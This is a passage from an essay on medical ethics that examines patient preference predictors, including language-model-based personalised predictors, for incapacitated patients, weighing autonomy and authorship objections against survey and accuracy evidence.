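The philosopher Stephen John accepts this argument, though he doubts that people would accept such an explanation as readily at a deathbed as at a dinner party. E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler, who published a detailed defence of the PPP in 2022, also deny that prediction implies causation. Being born in the American Midwest might predict refusing aggressive treatment without causing anyone to refuse it. People there might, for example, be more reluctant to burden others, and even that reluctance would not fully determine each person's choice.

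These replies show that a predictor need not assume that demographics control what people want. They don't fully solve the legal puzzle, because a court can refuse to rely on the bus numbers even if it doesn't think those numbers caused anything. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler therefore point to differences between a court and a hospital. A predictor is supposed to use all the available evidence, including any about the individual. The family can also correct the prediction, unless the hospital has decided to follow it over the family's objections.

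They also argue that the bus company is presumed not liable, so the statistics have to overcome that presumption. If a patient with moderate Alzheimer's disease develops pneumonia and nobody knows whether she would want a ventilator, neither choice is presumed correct. The hospital also can't decline to decide, as a court can by dismissing a weak claim, because leaving her without a ventilator is also a decision.

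This reply works well for the ventilator but poorly for CPR. Jardas and his co-authors acknowledge that doctors still give CPR unless they have clear reason to think the patient opposed it. CPR is also the treatment for which Starke and colleagues tested their models. Since staff would give CPR anyway, only a prediction that the patient doesn't want it would change her treatment. That prediction would have to overcome a presumption, as the bus statistics do, so the objection remains strongest in these cases.

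When a patient has no family, friends or known wishes, there is little besides statistics to indicate what they would want. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler argue that using statistics is least objectionable in this case, because nothing better is available. They are right about the lack of alternatives, but that doesn't make every statistic acceptable. Mr T, the man with throat cancer, had nobody to speak for him, and his doctor proposed using a statistic about his race.

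### Reasons the patient would recognise

John agrees that predictors need not treat people's preferences as caused by their demographics, but he is still uneasy about them. He thinks people can act autonomously on preferences they endorse, whatever caused those preferences. He concludes that, to respect someone's autonomy, others should work out what she wants by using categories she would endorse. Most predictors would also use some categories she would not endorse, because their builders include whatever correlates with people's preferences.

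John imagines a woman, Jane, who grew up in a churchgoing community and decided on reflection that its teachings are true. An algorithm uses her religious background to predict what she would want in a complicated case she never considered. Jane might happily have consulted it herself to find out what she thought. If the algorithm could predict her preference just as accurately from her age, which plays no part in how she sees herself, John thinks that using her age would fail to respect her autonomy, even though the answer is the same. Similarly, he might prefer a birthday present chosen by a son who tried to think as he does over one chosen by Amazon's software, even if the software was more likely to get it right.

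In his 2019 paper on Mr T, Sharadin raises a related problem about which facts a model should use. Religion seems a suitable input for predicting end-of-life preferences, but preferring American football to basketball doesn't, even if it were a strong predictor, because it is a marginal part of most people's identity. The same presumably applies to owning a pet or liking yellow, which Rid and Wendler mentioned as possible predictors.

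Sharadin expects reasonable people to disagree about which facts to include and how much weight to give ethnicity compared with religion. He suggests weighting the resulting models equally. The disagreement about weights is less serious than he implies, at least if the aim is to find out what the patient wants. A regression estimates the weights from data, and researchers can test which set predicts better. People would need to argue about whether ethnicity matters more than religion only if the weights were meant to express the patient's identity.

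Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler reply to John that he confuses reasons with evidence. A predictor uses a Midwestern birthplace as evidence of what the patient wants, not as a reason to withhold treatment, and her own reasons may be quite different. Relatives use evidence in this way too. A husband might notice that his wife always leaves the room when a hospital drama comes on, and conclude that she would hate to die in intensive care, though she would never give her television habits as a reason for refusing treatment. He might also generalise from other people, reasoning that she was a nurse and that nurses tend to refuse such treatment.

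They also argue that respecting someone's autonomy is about how her own life goes, and that a surrogate's reasons for choosing a treatment, such as a breathing tube, are not part of the patient's life, even though the treatment is. They borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagines meeting a stranger on a train and coming to want very much for her to succeed. If a friend of Parfit's later helped the stranger, that would be kind, but it would do nothing for Parfit's autonomy, because her success is not part of his life.

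This goes too far. Suppose a doctor withholds CPR from a Black patient out of contempt, and the patient would have refused it anyway. The outcome is what the patient wanted, but most people would say the doctor has wronged him. Jardas et al. could answer that this wrong is not a failure to respect his autonomy. Even so, the example shows that patients can have a complaint about the reasons for a decision as well as its result.

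In their most useful example, a patient called Tilquin is unconscious after a car accident. She was not proud of her birthplace and didn't want anyone to consider it when making decisions for her. The predictor has a 55% chance of matching her treatment wishes without her birthplace and a 75% chance with it. They conclude that her autonomy is a reason to enter her birthplace, while her wish about how others should decide is a reason not to. Mainz (2022) bases a separate objection on this kind of wish in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*.

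For every 100 patients like Tilquin, leaving out birthplace would mean 20 more who got a treatment they would not have chosen. That seems a large harm to accept in order to avoid using a category they disliked. If the difference were 2 patients in 100, John's view would be much more attractive.

Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler also imagine a game show in which a woman guesses her spouse's answers to a series of medical questions. The couple win a million dollars if she gets them all right. Most people would want their spouse to use whatever method worked, including evidence they would never use themselves. But the prize depends only on correct answers, so the example can't test John's claim that something else also matters at the bedside.

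John accepts that matching a patient's wishes is one part of respecting her autonomy, so autonomy can even favour a predictor that uses categories she wouldn't endorse. He still prefers relatives because they at least try to reason as the patient would. The evidence on projection weakens this argument, since the spouses' predictions in Moorman and colleagues' study followed their own preferences far more closely than their partners'. A husband who imagines himself in the hospital bed is also relying on a fact about someone other than the patient. He may be trying to find out what his wife wants, but a doctor who consults a predictor is trying to do the same.

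Starke and Jox (2024) argue in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* that respecting a patient requires understanding the personal reasoning behind her preferences, which comes from knowing her and her story well. Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether a grandfather wants treatment if he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, even if nobody knows why. They add that relatives would probably predict better if closeness often gave them this kind of understanding. But knowing why is useful in practice, because a daughter who knows that her father dreads being dependent on others can apply that to an illness that no survey described.

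### What a prediction should match

Doctors arguably should not follow some preferences. Sharadin imagines that victims of long-term domestic abuse are less likely to want palliative care because they have come to believe they deserve to suffer. He thinks a predictor should not use this correlation. Leaving out the abuse would make the model less accurate about what these patients would choose, so the argument for leaving it out has to be that some choices should not be carried out.

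Earp and colleagues accept a similar point in reply to the philosopher Ben Schwan, who asked what a predictor should identify. They answer that it should identify the treatment most consistent with a patient's deeper values, which is not always the one she would have chosen. Someone with a morbid fear of needles might have refused intravenous drugs that she otherwise wanted. They think this fear is not a reason for her surrogates to refuse the drugs once she is unconscious.

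This is sensible, but it creates a problem for research on accuracy. If a participant says no because of a phobia, a model or surrogate that predicts no is counted as correct, although on this view the answer is wrong. To identify such cases, researchers would have to ask people about their reasons as well as their choices, and someone would have to judge which reasons count. That judgment could easily become a way of overruling patients whose values seem strange to their doctors.

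### Getting the right treatment without having chosen it

Suppose a surgeon removes a competent patient's gallbladder without asking her, because he is sure she would agree. He is right, but he has still wronged her, because the decision was hers. The authorship objection starts from cases like this. Autonomy means making or authorising one's own choices, so giving a patient the treatment she would have chosen is not enough to respect her autonomy.

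Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, makes an objection of this kind to the P4. It applies at least as strongly to a demographic predictor, which has even less to do with the individual. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, set out the argument that he attacks in five steps:

1. Substituted judgment makes it possible to respect an incapacitated patient's autonomy.
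2. Respecting her autonomy means choosing what she would choose.
3. Choosing what she would choose requires finding out her treatment preferences.
4. The predictor can find them out.
5. So using the predictor respects her autonomy.

Most research on accuracy concerns step 4, but Annoni challenges steps 1 and 2. He argues that respecting autonomy takes more than delivering the right treatment. He also argues that if doctors could respect a patient's autonomy by acting on her presumed values, they could do the same with patients who can decide for themselves. A doctor could then secretly give a competent patient a placebo and still respect her autonomy, as long as she would probably prefer this.

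Earp and colleagues agree that autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences, and say they never claimed otherwise. But they deny that their view would permit the placebo, because deceiving a competent patient undermines her own choice. An unconscious patient can't choose, so the best others can do is follow her directive or, failing that, the values she held when she was last autonomous. They describe respect for autonomy as a spectrum, on which such decisions rank below the patient's own choice but above a judgment based only on her best interests.

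Their answer to the placebo case is convincing, because the doctor could have asked the patient. They are less convincing when they argue that Annoni's standard would rule out many accepted practices, such as directives, broad consent to biobanks, repeat prescriptions and emergency treatment of unconscious patients. People who sign a directive or a biobank form authorise something, even if they can't foresee the details. Doctors who give an unconscious stranger emergency treatment can justify it by the benefit to her, without any theory about her autonomy. These examples show that consent doesn't have to be specific, but they don't show that a prediction can replace it.

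Part of the disagreement is about what "autonomy" means. It can mean sovereignty (control over what is one's own to decide) or authenticity (having one's life go in line with one's own values). *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German physicians, points out that if autonomy means sovereignty, neither a predictor nor a surrogate provides it, because someone else decides in both cases. It adds that if autonomy means authenticity, more accurate predictions can help, though less so for atypical patients.

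In *Sovereignty, authenticity and the patient preference predictor*, Schwan (2022) agrees with Jardas et al. that autonomy does not rule out predictors in general. He thinks that particular uses could still violate a patient's autonomy and would need safeguards. A hospital might violate it, for example, by following a prediction over the objections of the person the patient appointed to decide for her.

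Authorship also explains why a directive has a special status. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". Writing a directive is making a decision, much like writing a will, and no court would rewrite a will on the grounds that most people of the writer's age leave more to their children.

Sharadin tests this with a case that goes beyond what any proponent of predictors recommends. A patient has signed a directive refusing extensive palliative care in exactly the situation she is now in. The hospital's ethics board finds that 99.94% of people like her want such care, decides that she must have been mistaken about her own preference, and gives her the care.

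The board could well be right about what she wants. Among a million people like her, 999,400 would want palliative care and 600 would not. If everyone wrote a directive and 1% of the directives misstated the person's preference, 9,994 people who wanted the care would refuse it by mistake, and 594 people who did not want it would refuse it as intended. About 94% of the refusals would be mistakes. The figures are artificial, and no existing predictor comes close to 99.94% accuracy, but they show that accuracy alone could justify ignoring a clear directive.

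Sharadin finds it hard to say what her complaint would be. She can't complain that she is unlikely to get the care she wants. He argues that she also can't complain simply that the board ignored her directive, if she wrote it only to get the treatment she wanted. But if the directive was a decision, she can complain that the board, like the surgeon, overruled her on something that was hers to decide, and being right about her preferences doesn't excuse that.

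The authorship objection is a strong reason to follow a clear directive over any prediction. It also implies that a surrogate chosen by the patient has an authority that a relative assigned by law lacks, even though studies have found that chosen surrogates predict patients' wishes no better. But it gives no reason to prefer an assigned relative to a predictor, because the patient authorised neither. If the patient had agreed in advance to the use of a predictor, the objection would be much weaker.

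### Justifying prediction without autonomy

In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, a summary for a wider audience, Annoni suggests that other goals, such as honouring a patient's unique identity and relieving the emotional and cognitive burdens on surrogates, could still justify building predictors.

Of Annoni's two goals, honouring a patient's unique identity might be a good reason to build a P4, but a demographic predictor can't achieve it because it leaves out what makes the patient different from people with the same recorded characteristics. The only goal left for a demographic predictor is relieving surrogates.

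Relieving surrogates is a worthwhile goal, because many suffer stress and guilt and doubt whether they decided correctly. But relief alone doesn't justify using a predictor. A machine that printed random answers might comfort a family just as much, provided nobody told them how it worked. The comfort is legitimate only if the prediction gives them information about the patient. Someone who justifies predictors by the relief they bring therefore still needs them to be accurate, and has to explain why a match with the patient's wishes matters.

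A predictor might not relieve families, and Funer and Hempeler cite critics who think it might add to their burden. A son who believes that his mother would want treatment may find it harder to say so after a computer has estimated an 80% chance that she would refuse. In *Keeping the humans in the loop*, Cordeiro and Kirjanenko worry that doctors could become more paternalistic if they relied on predictions and left out the people closest to the patient.

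### Two predictions with the same accuracy

The objections are easier to assess when two predictions are equally accurate. Suppose that Anna and Beth are both in a coma after a stroke, and neither left a directive. The doctors know only demographic facts about Anna, and 70% of women like her refuse CPR. They have no useful demographic data about Beth, but her husband remembers that, after visiting an uncle on a ventilator, she said she would never want to end up like that. Suppose also that studies show 70% of people who make such remarks refuse CPR. For both women, a prediction of refusal has a 70% chance of being right.

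The figure for Beth also comes from other people. Her husband knows what she said, but he can judge how well such remarks predict a decision about CPR only from experience with other people who have made them. So anyone who accepts her remark as evidence accepts that facts about others can help show what a patient wants.

The two predictions still differ, because the patient's own views could influence only the one about Beth. Suppose that half of all patients refuse CPR, and that 70% of those who refuse it have made a remark like Beth's, compared with 30% of those who want it. The same percentages could apply to membership in Anna's demographic group. But Beth would probably not have made the remark if she had wanted CPR, whereas Anna would have been the same age and sex whatever she wanted.

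This also helps explain the bus case. If the bus had belonged to another company, an eyewitness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still have run 99% of the blue buses. It also supports the concern about atypical patients. If Anna is one of the 30% who want CPR, her wishes could not have affected the prediction.

The remark is therefore better evidence in one respect, although it is no more accurate. It may also show some of Beth's reasons, which would satisfy John. It does much less to answer the authorship objection, because Beth was reacting to what she had just seen, not deciding about her own care. She may have been thinking of the ventilator, not CPR.

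Someone who thinks that only matching the patient's wishes matters must treat the two predictions as equally good. If the demographic prediction became 71% accurate, they would have to say that the doctors now had a better basis for deciding about Anna than about Beth. They would also have to accept predictions based on favourite colours, and override directives if the statistics were extreme enough. Proponents can avoid these conclusions by giving some weight to what the patient herself said or decided, as Earp and colleagues do when they put directives first, but they then accept that accuracy isn't the only thing that matters.

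Someone who prefers the remark has to say how much accuracy they would give up for it. If remarks were right 65% of the time and demographic predictions 75%, following the remarks would cause 100 more mistakes in every 1,000 patients. It is reasonable to prefer the remark when the two are equally accurate, or nearly so, but preferring it however inaccurate it is would mean giving many patients treatment they didn't want in order to decide for them in a more personal way.

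The two kinds of evidence can be combined when both are available for the same patient. If she belonged to Anna's group and had also made Beth's remark, the chance that she would refuse CPR would rise to about 84%, assuming the two pieces of evidence are independent. If she had instead said something equally strong in favour of treatment, the chance would be 50%. A critic who says that group data are no evidence would have to ignore her demographics in both cases, but one who says that they are the wrong kind of evidence can accept these probabilities and still dispute how doctors may use them.

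Critics also have to apply the same standard to families. If Beth's husband remembered no remark of hers and guessed from what he would want for himself, his guess would reflect her own views no more than Anna's age reflects hers. Critics must then explain what should happen to Anna, because ignoring the group data doesn't give her more control over the decision. If her doctors judge her best interests by asking what a reasonable person would want, they are again relying on other people's preferences, and may not have checked how much those people resemble her.

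## Asking people whether they want to be predicted

Nobody had asked Anna whether she wanted her doctors to use a prediction about her. She might have said no, even if the prediction was likely to be right. A healthy woman might learn that a model would predict her treatment wishes correctly 71% of the time, and that her daughter would do so 65% of the time. Choosing her daughter would lower her chance of getting the treatment she wants by 6 percentage points, and she may think that is worth it.

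The figures give her a reason to reconsider if she chose her daughter because she thought her daughter would know what she wanted, but not if she wants the decision to stay in the family or wants no computer involved in her death.

### The objection from higher-order preferences

Mainz calls a preference about treatment first-order and a preference about how others predict it second-order. He imagines Adam, who has not spoken to his mother for years and feels strongly that she should have no say if he loses capacity. Adam then has a severe brain haemorrhage. He would not want to stay on life support, but he never told anyone. His mother guesses this correctly, and all his other relatives guess the opposite. If the doctors respect his wish to exclude her, they will follow the other relatives' guess and keep him on life support.

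Mainz argues that autonomy gives doctors a reason to respect both kinds of preference. He sees no principled reason to put the first-order preference ahead without evidence of how strongly a patient holds each one. Using a PPP by default could therefore violate a patient's autonomy as much as choosing a treatment without regard to her wishes. Mainz sees John's objection to categories the patient would not endorse as one instance of this broader problem.

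Adam's case is an odd illustration, because if a PPP predicted his wish correctly, both of his preferences would be satisfied. His life support would end, and his mother would have no say. The objection applies more directly to someone who doesn't want a predictor used at all. Mainz cites a survey in which about 15% of patients took that view. He adds that proponents would not choose a treatment by default based on such a percentage, so they should not choose a method that way either.

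This comparison is less damaging than he thinks. If doctors knew nothing else about a patient, proponents would choose the treatment that most similar people want. The same reasoning favours using the PPP as the method, because about five in six of those who gave a clear answer in that survey supported it. A critic has to argue that this reasoning is inadequate for choosing either the treatment or the method.

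Mainz was answering a defence of the PPP by Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler. They treat opposition to a PPP like Tilquin's wish about her birthplace, as a reason that counts but does not come from autonomy. They also say that most patients care more about getting the right treatment than about how others choose it. If that is true, it supports using a PPP for most people, but it doesn't help a doctor decide about a patient who is an exception.

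Mainz himself also raises the problem of an infinite regress. The best way to find out whether Adam would have wanted a PPP used might be to use a PPP, the best way to find out whether he would have wanted it used for that purpose might be to use it again, and so on. Mainz concedes that people may care about some levels more than others. Few people have any view on how others should predict their views about prediction, so the regress probably stops after a step or two. Asking Adam while he was well would have avoided it.

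The objection also applies to relatives, because they too predict what the patient wants. Mainz thinks only the best-interests standard escapes it, since doctors who follow that standard don't predict what the patient wants, but he considers ignoring the patient's preferences one of the standard's biggest weaknesses. Even this exemption is doubtful, because if a patient wants her daughter to decide, doctors who decide on the patient's best interests themselves ignore her preference about the method. Mainz recommends that work on the PPP continue, with better ways of taking second-order preferences seriously.

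### What patients say

*Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity* (Rid, Wesley and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of 1,169 patients at a tertiary care centre, 59.8% of those approached. At least 80% rated six of eight listed goals as important. When asked which goal mattered most, 38.8% chose getting the treatments they wanted or avoiding those they didn't, 20.0% chose sparing their family stress or expense, and 14.6% chose having their family help decide. The other 25.0% named no single goal.

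Jardas and his co-authors rely on this survey for their claim about most patients, but 38.8% is not a majority, and almost as many people (34.6%) put one of the two family goals first. The claim might still hold if people had to choose between accuracy and a family goal, since those who named no single goal would then pick one.

However, people who put family first do not necessarily oppose a predictor. Someone who wants to spare her children stress might welcome one if it does relieve them. Some people want their family involved because they believe the family knows their wishes. Jardas and his co-authors cite data in which only 21.8% of patients gave priority to family involvement when the family did not know what the patient wanted.

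A 2016 article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, the source of Mainz's 15%, reports what patients thought of the PPP itself. It gives the same number of respondents and response rate, so the two sets of results evidently come from one questionnaire and are not independent. Respondents imagined losing capacity in a car accident and said how they would want a PPP used if it made surrogates' predictions more accurate.

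| What the respondent would want | Share |
| --- | --- |
| The family receives the prediction and decides | 54% |
| Doctors follow the prediction unless the family objects | 18% |
| Doctors follow the prediction even if the family objects | 7% |
| No use of a PPP | 15% |
| No clear answer | about 6% |

Overall, 78.9% wanted a PPP used in some way. Even if everyone who ignored the questionnaire were opposed, supporters would still make up about 47% of all the patients approached. But most supporters wanted a PPP only to give their family more information, and just 7% would let a prediction override the family.

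The question assumes that the tool improves accuracy, so people who approve of it have not said how large the improvement must be. They might answer differently if they heard that the best Swiss model was wrong about CPR for 29 people in 100. Earp and colleagues said in April 2026 that they would publish findings on how much accuracy people require. Without such findings, nobody can say whether a gain of 3 or 12 percentage points would be enough for most patients.

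### Relatives, doctors and the public

The 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* mostly liked the idea. One woman who was making decisions for her husband of over 60 years thought it might be reassuring to know that other people had contributed to the prediction. Several recommended it for others but saw no need for it themselves because they were sure they knew what the patient wanted, though the accuracy studies suggest that some of them were wrong.

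Their views on authority are more troublesome for anyone designing a consent form. Twenty-four of the 26 said that the surrogate should decide whether to use a PPP, because surrogates carry the responsibility and should therefore control the method. If surrogates have the final say on the method, a patient's answer on the form is only advice to them. The sample was small and recruited through clinicians, so the proportion is only a rough guide.

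Doctors' views vary across studies. For *AI support for ethical decision-making around resuscitation*, Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and colleagues (2021) interviewed health professionals at a university hospital about CPR decisions. The professionals described not knowing what patients wanted, having too little time, and letting personal bias influence care. Many were open to AI support. In *Up close and personal*, a blog post about the project, Biller-Andorno (2021) says this openness surprised the team, because lay people and academics had typically first responded that AI should stay out of life-or-death decisions.

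The 400 German anaesthesiologists and internists surveyed for *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* were more hesitant. In their written comments, 146 raised the risk of dehumanising the decision, 55 feared that doctors would rely on the tool too much, and 46 mentioned wrong predictions. But 122 expected faster decisions, and 88 expected more objective ones. One doctor wrote that irrational decisions are sometimes legitimate too, and that a program would not consider them.

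These studies do not show that patients are keener on prediction than doctors are. The patients were told to assume that the tool improved accuracy, whereas the German doctors were given no information about how accurate it was. Doctors who doubted that it would work therefore had good reason to hesitate.

Surveys from 2026 cover medical AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence about preference prediction:

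- *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* reports the views of 21 members of patient and family advisory councils, most of them white and highly educated. On a five-point scale, they strongly agreed that patients should be informed about AI use (4.48), were close to neutral on needing an opt-out (3.33), and firmly rejected letting AI make treatment decisions by itself (1.38).
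- Lindinger, Schiermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ Perspectives on Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Personalized Medicine*, surveyed European heart patients about decisions on implanted defibrillators. Patients broadly rejected mandatory use and full delegation to AI, but were significantly more willing to delegate to "personalised risk prediction".
- Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) describes a poll in which accuracy outweighed every other attribute. People preferred systems at least as good as medical specialists. For preference prediction that would be a low bar, since doctors have often done worse at it than relatives.

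The British public is split on AI in clinical decisions, with 37% in favour and 38% against, according to King's College London's *use of ai in healthcare*. Strong opponents outnumber strong supporters by 15% to 8%. American patients' support for a PPP in the 2010s may therefore not carry over to one that a hospital now introduces as AI.

### Putting the question on a directive

A hospital could add a question about prediction to its advance directive form. The form should offer the four options in the table, because a yes-or-no box would miss most of what the 2016 results show. It should also ask what to do if no relative is available, and whether the person objects to the use of particular data, such as birthplace or ethnicity.

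The form also has to settle whose view prevails. *Surrogate Perspectives* suggests that patients and surrogates discuss the method in advance, and that a patient who can't reach agreement consider naming a different surrogate. Earp and colleagues would use their proposed predictor by default if the patient is known to have wanted it, and otherwise let the family help decide whether and how to use it. An opt-out should be at least as binding as an opt-in, because a son who looks at a prediction his mother refused can't easily forget it.

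Some people will want to let their family depart from their written directives. *Using a self-directed workbook to support advance care planning* reports that 21 of 44 care-home residents wanted family or friends to follow their directives exactly. Ten were comfortable with departures, especially to spare the family burden or suffering, and nine were unsure. The form could also ask about this.

People need to know what a model predicts before they can sensibly say whether they want it used on them. Biller-Andorno's team found it hard to settle what the model should predict, even for CPR. It could predict the resuscitation order a patient actually had, the one she would have wanted, or the one she and her doctor would probably have agreed on. It could also predict what would be best for her given the likely outcomes. A patient who agrees to a prediction of what she would have wanted has not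 agreed to the other three.

She also needs to know which facts about her the model uses, whose answers it was trained on, when those answers were collected, and how often it is wrong compared with the alternatives. On the Swiss CPR question, the best model was wrong about 29 times in 100, partners 36 to 44 times, and the majority guess 41 times. A hospital offering a purely demographic model should give her that model's error rate, roughly 37 in 100.

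An average error rate can still mislead someone with unusual wishes. Jardas and his co-authors suggest letting people who still have capacity see what the PPP predicts for them and note any disagreement in their directive. An 80-year-old woman without a partner might see that the PPP gives her a 38% chance of wanting CPR, and learn that a hospital using a 50% cut-off would treat this as a refusal. If she does want CPR, she can say so in her directive, and her doctors will no longer need a prediction on that question. This seems the best form of disclosure, because she can see whether the prediction is wrong for her.

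The wording of the question should be tested before use, because heart patients reacted differently to the terms "AI" and "personalised risk prediction". The question should also make clear whether consent covers later versions of the model. A person who agreed in 2027 to a model using age and sex has not necessarily agreed to one that uses her religion in 2037. Using private messages or medical records requires separate permission.

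The authorship objection is much weaker if a person opts in with this information. Although she has not chosen the treatment, she has chosen how others should choose it, much as she would by naming her daughter as surrogate. Opting in is a decision, as writing a directive is for Funer and Hempeler. If she has seen and accepted the list of inputs, John's complaint about categories she would not endorse is also much weaker. However, her consent does not make the model more accurate. It may be badly calibrated for people like her, and the hospital is still responsible for checking it.

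### People who never answered

Most people don't write directives, so for most patients the default will decide whether anyone uses a prediction. An opt-in system treats silence as refusal, which, on the 2016 figures, goes against the wishes of 79% of patients to protect 15%. An opt-out system treats silence as consent and goes against the wishes of the 15% instead.

A simple count of supporters and objectors favours an opt-out policy, but it treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad. Suppose that using a predictor on someone who opposed it is *k* times as bad as failing to use it for someone who wanted it. An opt-out policy is then better only if *k* is below about 5.2 (78.9 divided by 15.2). *k* may be higher than that, because a supporter who goes without a prediction loses only a somewhat better chance of getting the right treatment, whereas an objector is certain to have a method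 used that she rejected. The case for an opt-out policy is strongest if the family only sees the prediction, because this intrudes least on objectors and is what most supporters wanted.

The right default may differ between countries. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* cites studies in which most older Korean and Japanese adults preferred to leave medical decisions to their family rather than decide alone. The survey may also have missed people who avoid the subject of incapacity, and the default will mostly apply to them.

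A survey result can't substitute for the consent of a patient who hasn't stated her wishes. Inferring that she would probably accept a PPP because 79% of other patients would is itself a group prediction, about whether she wants to be predicted. Someone who thinks group data can't justify a decision about her treatment won't accept the same kind of data as permission to use a PPP. Proponents therefore have to defend using a PPP by default on the basis of its expected benefit to patients like her. The present default, under which state law picks a relative, has to be defended in the same way.

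Even the survey provides little evidence about unrepresented patients such as Mr T. More than two thirds of the supporters wanted their family to receive the prediction and decide, but he has no family. The 7% who would let it override relatives come closest to accepting what his doctors might do, but they were choosing between a model and people they knew. Some of the others might well prefer a prediction to a decision by doctors they don't know, but the survey can't show how many because it described a patient with a family.

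## Adding the patient's own words, records and values

Mr T has no family to speak for him, but he may have left other evidence of what he wanted, such as a letter, an old questionnaire or a remark that a nurse wrote in his notes. A demographic predictor uses none of it. Proponents' main response to the objection that predictors use only group data is to build one that uses this evidence. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposed such a tool, the personalised patient preference predictor (P4), in 2024 and described it as a kind of "digital psychological twin" of the patient.

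### How a P4 would work

A P4 would be a large language model adapted to one person. Large language models learn to predict the next word from huge amounts of text, and can then answer questions in ordinary language. As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not completed or formally tested a detailed prototype, so the steps below describe a plan.

1. Gather text by or about the patient. It could include emails, blog posts, social media, health records and transcripts of conversations with doctors. People could also produce material for the purpose while they are well, by answering questions about hypothetical treatments or making choices that trade one value against another. If the patient has already lost capacity, relatives could answer questions about her.
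2. Adapt the model. In fine-tuning, builders train an existing model a little further on the patient's text, which changes some of its internal settings. They can give health records more influence than shopping history by running the model over the records more times. The alternative is prompting, which leaves the model unchanged and supplies the patient's text along with the question.
3. Ask about the decision. The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would choose, how she would want others to decide for her, and how strong and certain these preferences are.
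4. Give the prediction to the surrogate and doctors, ideally with a level of confidence and some reasons. In one example, the model points to an email from June 1990. In it, a man called John told a friend how sad he was that a stroke had left the friend's father unable to communicate, and added that he would not want doctors to prolong his own life in that condition.

Builders could also start from a model trained on population surveys. The group data would give a first estimate, and the personal evidence would raise or lower it, as a remark like Beth's raised the chance of refusing CPR from 70% to 84%.

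If a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) worked, it would help the patients whose preferences a demographic predictor always gets wrong. S, for example, is a young woman in a persistent vegetative state. Most young women like her might not want tube feeding to continue, but a P4 might predict from her own writing that she would. It could also answer questions about situations that no survey described, though its answers could be wrong.

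A language model's answer can also depend on irrelevant details of the question. Sharadin points out that changing a prompt's politeness or word choice can have a substantial effect. Earp and colleagues suggest combining the answers to several versions of a question and training the people who ask them. That should make the answers more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. According to the 2024 proposal, language models can also sound equally confident whether or not they have good evidence, so a P4 would need a separate, well-tested measure of its uncertainty.

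### Tests on medical choices

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler prototype called ACPAgent on 15 people in Singapore, all aged 40 or over. Six could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them. Participants first listed the activities and goals of care that mattered to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then said whether they would want CPR in each of five scenarios, from a treatable infection to a final illness with weeks to live. After each choice, they saw the agent's recommendation and could correct it. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and the researchers added each round's answers to the prompt for the next.

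Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). But in nine of those cases, the person had first chosen the opposite of what the agent recommended, then changed their mind to accept its recommendation. The agent matched people's first choices in only 56 cases (74.7%).

The lower figure is the better measure of prediction, because a patient in a coma can't read the agent's reasons and change her mind. The nine changes may have occurred because the explanations helped people notice something they cared about, or because a fluent argument swayed them. The study doesn't show which happened.

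The participants' answers, which the paper lists in full, also allow a comparison with two very simple methods.

| Method | Matches in all 75 choices | Matches in the last 60 choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACPAgent | 56 | 44 |
| Most common answer to each scenario | 53 | 41 |
| Repeating the person's previous answer | not possible in the first round | 43 |

The agent did barely better than either. The majority guess has a small unfair advantage because it uses the answers of the same 15 people, but with so few participants, a gap of three matches means little. Sim and colleagues built the prototype to study how people would react to such an agent, and it serves that purpose well, but these results aren't good evidence that the agent had learned much about anyone's values.

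This matters because others now cite the higher figure. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the page of a Singapore team developing a P4, mentions 86.7% agreement in an early prototype. The team's current design is a "patient co-pilot" that uses scenarios to learn how someone weighs longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others. It would show which values led to each recommendation and point out inconsistencies.

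A better test would recruit far more patients, together with their surrogates, and have the surrogate and the agent predict each patient's answers to the same questions. Suppose an agent were right 82% of the time in a sample of 15 patients, and its accuracy for individual patients varied with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for its average accuracy would run from about 74% to 90%, which includes the 78% that surrogates achieved on the easier scenarios in the 2007 comparison. Asking each patient more questions could not make up for the small sample, because the agent might be much more accurate for some patients than for others.

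Busy patients may also not want to answer a long series of questions about their choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4 a sample of answers from a choice experiment, and it predicted the rest with an average accuracy of about 70%. In a separate test of how much data the model needed, accuracy was 53% with five sample questions and 64% with ten, then levelled off.

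Even 70% accuracy doesn't show that the model had learned how patients differed from one another. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues describe the earlier success as predicting average choices in data where people had similar preferences. They say it remains unclear whether language models can predict choices that differ between individuals. Starke and colleagues' personalised model, which used survey answers about values and no language model, predicted preferences about CPR correctly at most 70.6% of the time.

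### Interviews compared with demographics

The best evidence that personal information improves predictions comes from surveys of social attitudes. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, covering their life stories and their views on society. The researchers then gave a language model different information about each person and asked it to predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. They have since revised the study using a much newer model, with these results:

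| Information used | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None: always choose the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
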